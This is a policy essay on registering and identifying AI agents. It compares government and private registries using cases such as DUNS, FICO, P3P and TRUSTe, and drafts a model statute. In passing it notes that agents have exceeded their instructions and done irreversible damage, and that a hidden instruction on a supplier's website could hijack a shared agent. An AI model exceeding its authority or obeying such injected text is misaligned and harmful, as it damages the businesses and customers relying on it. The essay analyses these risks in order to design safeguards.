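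Courts could also make registration a practical necessity without any new statute. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue this from ordinary negligence law in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do irreversible damage, so a company that deploys one should foresee such harm and can't excuse itself by saying that the particular action was unpredictable. A court then weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority.

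The people promoting this registration system designed it themselves, and their argument only partly supports it. A company could limit and revoke its own agents' authority with internal software, without registering them anywhere. The case for a registry is stronger for a business that admits other people's agents.

Suppose a shop receives 200,000 agent visits a year and a registry charges 10 cents to check each one, or $20,000 in total. If the checks would prevent $15,000 of harm to customers, the shop can reasonably skip them. If the registry cuts its price to 5 cents, the checks cost $10,000 and skipping them starts to look careless. The registry is then limited in how far it can raise its price, because above 7.5 cents the checks again cost more than the harm they prevent. But a shop can't be sure how a court will estimate the harm, so a cautious one might keep paying well over 7.5 cents.

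On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. A judgment could influence what later courts regard as reasonable care from AI developers, even if it does not mention a registry.

Regulators could also identify agents through banks, which already have to verify who their customers are. If a regulator extended that duty to agents, a bank would need to know which agent had ordered a payment and for whom. Visa's and Mastercard's directories might be the easiest place to look. The rule could bring both companies business without naming them, as income checks did for The Work Number. The card networks could go further without a regulator. If their contracts made shops pay for fraud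 by unregistered agents, most shops would probably turn those agents away.

### Three proposals

Researchers disagree about how much of the work of identifying AI agents governments should leave to companies. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* expects private firms to build most of the infrastructure agents need. Hadfield wants the law to create public registers of advanced models and of agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes requiring agents to act through a new kind of company with human owners.

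| | Chan | Hadfield | Arbel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the registry | Mostly companies | Government | The state or a body it designates |
| What it lists | Whatever the market needs | Frontier models, and agents | Companies that AI agents run |
| Who must check it | Nobody, at first | Businesses that buy from or deal with the AI | Businesses and platforms that deal with agents |
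| Main sanction | New rules if problems appear | Loss of registration | Loss of assets, penalties for the unregistered |

Chan argues that incentives will lead developers to build spending limits and undo buttons, because people will prefer agents they can control. Websites want to keep out spam but admit agents that buy things, so he expects them to pay for ways to tell the two apart. In his view, the only task that clearly requires government is giving suppliers a way, such as a public key, to verify an official ID that a business's agent shows them.

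Companies have less reason to build protection against failures that affect everybody. Several businesses might use the same inventory agent, and a single hidden instruction on a supplier's website could hijack it at every one. Chan also doubts whether private systems will always be secure, treat all agents alike and work with one another. A service that blocks bots could secretly exempt some agents, perhaps its owner's. He found no evidence of such favouritism yet, so he proposes that consumer and cybersecurity agencies monitor the systems. If they found a problem, the government could bring companies together to write standards, regulate them or provide the infrastructure itself.

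Lock-in is the best reason to doubt this plan, because switching gets more expensive while agencies wait for evidence. If agencies connected twenty systems a year to a private registry and each cost $2.5 million to convert, switching after three years of monitoring would cost $150 million. At a 5% discount rate, the registry's owner could therefore charge up to $7.5 million more a year before switching saved money. GAO documented the problems with DUNS in 2012, and the government stopped using the number ten years later.

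Utah's experience also supports Chan, since the state acted early on digital signatures and its licence went almost unused. He also says that governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid a government system because they fear surveillance. Both histories are compatible with modest early action. Chan thinks it may be worth bringing companies together to agree on standards even if private systems turn out well, and officials could do that now without choosing a product.

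Chan and the other authors differ most over people who never chose to deal with an agent. His incentives work through customers, who can refuse a bad product. Arbel and colleagues point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check anything. They add that some customers prefer not to know, including money launderers and businesses that want to avoid blame. Chan's approach may be enough if agents mostly harm their own users and trading partners, but the case for compulsory registration grows stronger the more they harm strangers.

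Hadfield begins with the problem of whom to sue if an AI agent signs a contract with a supplier and fails to pay. The user who sent the agent is the obvious defendant, but the supplier may have no way to find that person. Corporations posed the same problem, and states solved it by making each one register a name and an address for receiving legal papers. Hadfield would require the same for agents. She argues that a private registry can't replace this requirement because its rules bind only its members and the parties to a transaction.

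Her register of frontier models, by contrast, is meant to let officials see what companies are building. She and two colleagues first proposed it in 2023. Developers would report a model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks to the government in confidence, without having to pass any test. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do for hiring without checking a worker's papers. Officials could cut off most of the trade in a dangerous model or agent by suspending its registration.

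That off-switch is the most useful part of Hadfield's plan and also the riskiest. If businesses had to check the register before every transaction, an outage would stop lawful agents everywhere, whereas employers could still hire people while E-Verify was offline. If an official suspended a registration by mistake, the developer could lose its customers overnight. Businesses could store each agent's last known status for, say, 24 hours to prevent harm from short outages, but a dangerous agent could keep working for up to a day after officials revoked its registration.

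Arbel and colleagues doubt that naming a human will always be enough. An agent can copy itself, split a job among other agents and make many decisions that its owner never sees. They therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A national registry would record its owners, its public keys and the limits on what each agent may do. A supplier could confirm within about a third of a second that an agent had authority to spend, for example, up to $10,000. The supplier would not normally learn who owned the company, but investigators could.

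The law would then punish the A-corp by taking its money. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, so the agents in charge would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents they trust. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and close. The argument requires only that AI systems respond to losing resources they need, whether or not they are conscious.

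The threat is weak when the A-corp has little to lose. Suppose one has $10,000 and could gain $30,000 by an illegal shortcut, with a 50% chance of being caught and owing $1 million. If it obeys the law, it keeps its $10,000. If it cheats, it is equally likely to end with $40,000 or nothing, an average of $20,000, so cheating pays. An A-corp with $1 million would end with about $530,000 on average if it cheated, so it would obey the law.

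Arbel and colleagues expect suppliers to refuse high-stakes deals with poorly funded A-corps, and their plan lets courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But a pedestrian injured by an A-corp's AI agent has no chance to refuse a deal, and the owner may be abroad or unable to pay. The law would probably need to set a minimum amount of capital or insurance, which small developers would find hardest to afford.

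Arbel and colleagues cite website certificates as proof that a registry could verify identities at very large scale. The technology works, but it spread under the control of browser makers rather than a state. A-corps would not face the lack of customers seen in Utah, because agents would have to register and businesses would have to check them. But that mandate would guarantee a market for whoever ran the registry, so the government would have to own the identifiers to avoid repeating its experience with DUNS numbers, which a private company owned.

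## What the cases share, and terms that would limit lock-in

A law that made businesses check AI agents against a registry would guarantee customers for whoever ran the registry. Several companies have held a similar position, with very different results.

| Case | Who built it? | How was it adopted? | On what terms? | Who could overrule it? | Was exit possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUNS number | Dun & Bradstreet | Officials named it in the federal purchasing rule | Sole-source contracts that limited use of the data | Officials, by changing the rule | Yes, 24 years after the rule named it |
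| FICO score | Fair Isaac | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted no other score | No cap on the price | FHFA | Partly, since 2026 |
| Credit ratings | Moody's and its rivals | Regulators attached legal benefits to them | Issuers pay, and no rule tested accuracy | The SEC and Congress | Partly, since 2010 |
| Website certificates | Certificate authorities | Browser makers set conditions for trusting them | Often free | Browser makers | Easy from an authority, hard from a browser |
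| E-Verify | US government | State laws and the federal purchasing rule required it | Free to employers | Congress | Not where a mandate applies |
| The Work Number | A company that Equifax later bought | Agencies had to verify income, and it was quick | Prices that Equifax says it can change at 30 days' notice | No single body | Only where rivals hold the records |
| Essential patents | Companies that contributed to standards | Standards bodies wrote the methods into standards | A FRAND promise without a price | Courts | Rarely, before the patent expires |

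### Whether naming a product raises its price

The FICO score is the best evidence that requiring a private product can raise its price. Lenders now pay far more for the same model, Classic FICO, so growth in services can't explain the increase. The requirement took away lenders' power to refuse, but the royalty rose only after FICO's contracts with the credit bureaus changed.

The DUNS number is weaker evidence of lock-in than its reputation suggests, because the government was buying more as its payments rose. But GSA's 25% discount suggests some mark-up.

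Equifax and Unocal gained pricing power although no rule named them. No law requires Equifax's The Work Number, yet the company charged at least twice as much in the two states where it had no competitor as in the two where it did. California's gasoline rules didn't mention Unocal either. State laws do name E-Verify, but employers pay nothing to use it.

Prices therefore depend less on a rule's wording than on whether buyers have a second supplier and, if not, whether anything limits what the sole supplier can charge. Naming a product in the rule matters because it excludes a second supplier from the start.

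### Whether adoption weakens quality

Only the credit ratings case has a proper before-and-after comparison, and rating quality fell after the SEC's 1975 rule. But issuers paid for those ratings, and the ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors paid, did not get worse after the SEC recognised it.

Payment by the rated party can't be the whole explanation either. Website operators pay the certificate authorities that vouch for them, yet browser makers have expelled careless authorities, including very large ones. A browser maker can stop trusting an authority without anyone's permission. A money market fund that needed top ratings to hold a security could not disregard the rating agencies in the same way. Regulatory adoption seems to do the most damage when it stops the people who rely on a certificate from rejecting it.

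The other cases provide little evidence on this claim. E-Verify has had no recent independent evaluation, and the FTC measured errors in credit files only after lenders had come to depend on the files, so there is no earlier error rate for comparison.

### Whether early builders capture the regulator

Unocal comes closest to meeting the test for capture if, as the FTC alleged, it misled California. The steel companies that packed a fire-safety vote also steered a rule, but they were defending an old product against a new one. Dun & Bradstreet, Fair Isaac and Moody's were adopted mainly because they were already widely used.

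Companies can also gain influence over a standard just by getting involved early and being well organised. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied this in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together write most international product standards. ISO and IEC committees settle the scope of a standard first and the details later. They can't reopen a settled question unless members reject the whole draft, so a company that first hears of a standard near the end can change very little.

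*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports a 2001–2002 survey of manufacturers in the US and four European countries, with 1,385 responses. 73% of US firms and 79% of European firms called early involvement important or very important when asked why they succeeded in changing a draft, and they rated no other reason as highly. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can influence the text, 83% of European firms typically knew about a relevant standard, compared with fewer than 70% of US firms.

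They attribute the gap to how each side organises standard-setting at home. Most European countries have one national body, which keeps firms informed and presents a single position internationally. The US has several hundred competing organisations, which treat what they know about forthcoming standards as a benefit for their own members. American interests tend to win in accounting standards, however, where American institutions are better organised, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary of their book in The Regulatory Review.

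Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, call the role of these institutional differences "largely accidental". A firm can therefore end up with a standard close to its existing practice without doing anything improper, so it would be wrong to allege capture based only on who won.

Büthe and Mattli's survey covered industries such as chemicals and steel, and the firms judged their own success. Its lesson about speaking with one voice also applies poorly to the IETF, which is writing the signing method for AI agents, because people take part there as individuals, not in national delegations. The lesson about timing applies well. Cloudflare and Google engineers edited the draft and agents already use it, so a shop owner who comments now is late, as is a regulator who waits for the finished text. But once Büthe and Mattli controlled for other factors, a firm's size made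 no difference to how often it took part, which is encouraging for small developers who get early notice.

### Two systems that went differently

Someone with power over the market made each of the seven systems in the table compulsory, or nearly so. That is why they left enough records to study, but it also makes adoption look like the normal outcome for systems that companies build early. Utah's licence for certificate authorities showed that a law can adopt a scheme and still attract almost no users. Two attempts to protect privacy online followed neither pattern.

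The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A website would describe its data practices in a standard file, and a browser would compare the file with the user's settings and block cookies from sites that didn't match. The World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, launched the project in 1997 and published the specification in 2002. By then, according to *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013), the threat of privacy regulation had receded and most companies had lost interest. The working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry participation.

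No American law required P3P on commercial websites, but governments required it on their own. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* explains that Congress ordered federal agencies in 2002 to publish machine-readable privacy policies, and that P3P was the only specification that met the requirement. Arkansas passed a similar law for state and local government, with a deadline of July 2004. That September, the Arkansas Office of Information Technology's *Machine Readable Privacy Policy Guidelines* (2004) used the state's own website as an example of a site that failed the validation test. In June 2009, three years after the working group closed, the federal page *Machine–Readable Privacy Policies (P3P)* (2009) still listed P3P as the standard.

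Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, told Out-Law that P3P failed because browser makers did not support it. Cranor puts more weight on websites' lack of any incentive to adopt it. The record of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, the main browser that supported P3P, favours her explanation. It blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable P3P summary. This gave sites a reason to post one, but many posted false ones. Cranor and her colleagues found errors in 11,176 of the 33,139 summaries they collected. Amazon's contained only the made-up code "AMZN". The browser checked for combinations of codes on a list of bad practices, so made-up codes passed. More browser support would have spread P3P further, but unless someone checked the summaries, it would probably have spread false ones too.

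TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display, for up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, TRUSTe's founders wanted private certification as an alternative to threatened FTC regulation. The plan worked, in that the FTC endorsed such seals in 1999. According to TRUSTe (2005), the agency also approved TRUSTe's children's programme in May 2001 as a safe harbour under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It was the third programme the FTC approved, so websites could choose among suppliers.

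Edelman compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically for spam, unwanted software and scams.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

His explanation is that a site with something to hide gains more from a seal, and that TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves. The gap remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more closely, had a better rate, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

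Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid everything that SiteAdvisor marked down, such as sending hundreds of emails. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those figures describe admission, while Edelman measured how certified sites behaved afterwards, so both could be right.

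Edelman estimates that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 2.3% in January 2001 and 3.4% by January 2006. His estimate assumes that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Members' trustworthiness had therefore begun to decline before the FTC approved TRUSTe's children's programme, which was only one part of its business. Someone who looked only at the later years might have blamed the decline on that approval.

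In November 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each recheck it allegedly missed, and agreed to report more about its children's programme. The FTC (2015) made the order final the next March. More than two years later, the FTC (2017) was still approving changes to TRUSTe's safe harbour.

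Lock-in can't explain why the FTC kept TRUSTe, because the FTC had approved other programmes and websites could have moved to them. A regulator may keep a poor supplier even when switching would be easy. P3P and TRUSTe are well documented because they failed in public, so these cases can't show how often early systems disappear unnoticed.

### Seven terms for agent standards

A government that adopts a registry or identifier for AI agents could set the following terms beforehand.

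1. Describe a function, never a product. DUNS is the main lesson, since its name in the purchasing rule prevented a competition. But the wording isn't enough, because P3P alone met a rule that described a function, and the FDA's "unique facility identifier" still means a DUNS number in practice. Officials should confirm that at least two suppliers qualify, or provide a public alternative.
2. Secure rights to the data after the contract ends. GSA won the right to keep Dun & Bradstreet's data, yet companies still had to prove their names and addresses again in 2022. The contract should let the government keep the records and also use them to validate the same organisations under a new supplier.
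3. Require portable identifiers. A website keeps its address when it changes certificate authority. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced plans for an Agent Name Service that would base agents' names on the same internet address system, according to Digital Identity NZ's *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure*. A portable name won't carry an agent's history with it. Chan compares the risk to a business that can't move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp.
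4. Keep the registry apart from the score. FHFA could admit a second credit score because lenders could calculate it from the same files. It has found the files themselves much harder to open to competition, and the bureaus that sell them also own one of the scores. If the company that lists an agent also grades it, a shop that wants a different grade may have to leave the registry.
5. Give operators a right to contest an entry. Borrowers have had this right since 1970. E-Verify offers workers no formal appeal after a final nonconfirmation, though the result can cost them their job. A registry should give its reasons, meet a deadline and, in most cases, leave the agent's status unchanged while it decides.
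6. Fix the licence terms before adoption. Motorola promised reasonable royalties without naming a figure, and then asked for $9 on a $200 console, where a court allowed about 4 cents. Fannie and Freddie didn't even get a promise. An agency has the most bargaining power before it issues the rule, when it should settle fees, limits on increases and patent licences.
7. Set a review date. Agencies were still following P3P in 2009, and GSA had no estimate of what leaving DUNS would cost when it signed the 2010 contract. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) strengthens oversight of the safe harbours that TRUSTe once belonged to. Programmes must now publish lists of their members, according to the FTC. They must also report every three years on how they check those members, and the FTC has spelled out its right to revoke approval, as BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle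 Blows* explains. An agent registry's review should add an independent test of a sample of entries and an estimate of the cost of leaving.

### What the terms would cost

Negotiating these terms takes time, and delay can make a useful system fail. P3P took five years to write, and companies' interest faded before it was finished. But much of that time went on arguments about how to classify data practices. A government can settle data rights and fees without settling such technical questions, and it can apply the terms to a registry that already exists. Putting off the negotiation may also take longer in the end. In 2012, GAO urged GSA to renegotiate its rights to DUNS data, and GSA announced new terms four years later.

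Companies may also invest less if they can't lock customers in. Ernst & Young still bid to check contractors' identities when the government was going to own the identifier, and certificate authorities still compete although a website can replace them in minutes. These examples suggest that companies will still offer services without lock-in when governments or websites already want to buy them. They don't show what companies chose not to build because the terms looked too strict.

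If a government has to pay for better terms, it can calculate their value. Suppose portable names and data rights cut its switching cost from $200 million to $80 million. At a 5% discount rate, the yearly premium it would tolerate before switching falls from $10 million to $4 million. If the supplier would otherwise have charged the maximum, the terms save $6 million a year and are worth up to $120 million as a single upfront payment. A supplier that needs more money to build can openly ask for part of that sum while rivals can still bid against it.

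Several registries could also leave shops with incompatible systems. Certificates avoid this because dozens of authorities use one format, so the government should insist on a common format and let the number of registries vary. This approach works less well for records of misconduct, because an operator expelled from one registry could join another that has no record of the expulsion. Having more than one registry would therefore require them to share expulsion records.

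### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a legislature is considering this sentence:

> A business shall not accept an order from an AI agent unless it is a registered agent.

Legislators might think they had avoided naming a product. But if only one registry exists when the law takes effect, its owner can charge every shop and every operator, with no limit on fees and no duty to explain a refusal. The phrase is also ambiguous, because in American company law a "registered agent" is the person who receives a company's legal papers. With the seven terms applied, the clause could read:

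> 1. A business shall not complete an order above $500 from an AI agent until it has verified who operates the agent and where a court can reach that operator.
> 2. A business may do this through any approved registry, or by any other method that gives the same information.
> 3. The agency shall publish its criteria and approve every registry that meets them.
> 4. A registry shall identify each agent by a name that the operator controls and can take elsewhere. When an operator moves, the old registry shall send its record to the new one.
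> 5. A registry shall not score the agents it lists.
> 6. A registry that refuses, suspends or removes an agent shall give the operator its reasons and decide any challenge within five working days. During a challenge it may suspend a listed agent only to prevent serious harm.
> 7. Before approval, a registry shall publish its fees and the most it may raise them each year, and shall license free of charge any patents that others need to use it. It shall also let the agency keep and reuse its records if approval ends.
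> 8. The duty in paragraph 1 begins once the agency has approved two registries with different owners or opened one of its own. It ends after five years unless the legislature renews it. Before any renewal, the agency shall test a sample of entries and publish the cost of leaving each registry.

Paragraph 2 does the most to hold down prices, because a shop that dislikes the fees can check an operator's identity itself. Its weakness is that a shop in a hurry might accept a false statement from the operator as "the same information", much as Internet Explorer accepted "AMZN". The agency would need to test the shops' own checks as well as the registries' entries.

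Paragraph 5 would force Experian, which now offers a registry and a score together, to separate them. The drawback is that a company that sees an agent's conduct is well placed to judge it. A milder rule could let the registry's operator keep its score as long as it gave rival scorers the same records at the same price. That rule would be easier to introduce but harder to police, because the registry's operator would have a reason to give its rivals late or incomplete data.

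The $500 threshold exempts small purchases, but an operator could split a large order into several below the limit, so the agency would have to count linked orders together. Paragraph 4 has a similar gap, because a record follows an operator that moves under its own name, but a dishonest operator can register under a new one. To prevent that, registries would have to check the person behind each name, and that person would then need the same right to contest an entry that paragraph 6 gives the operator.
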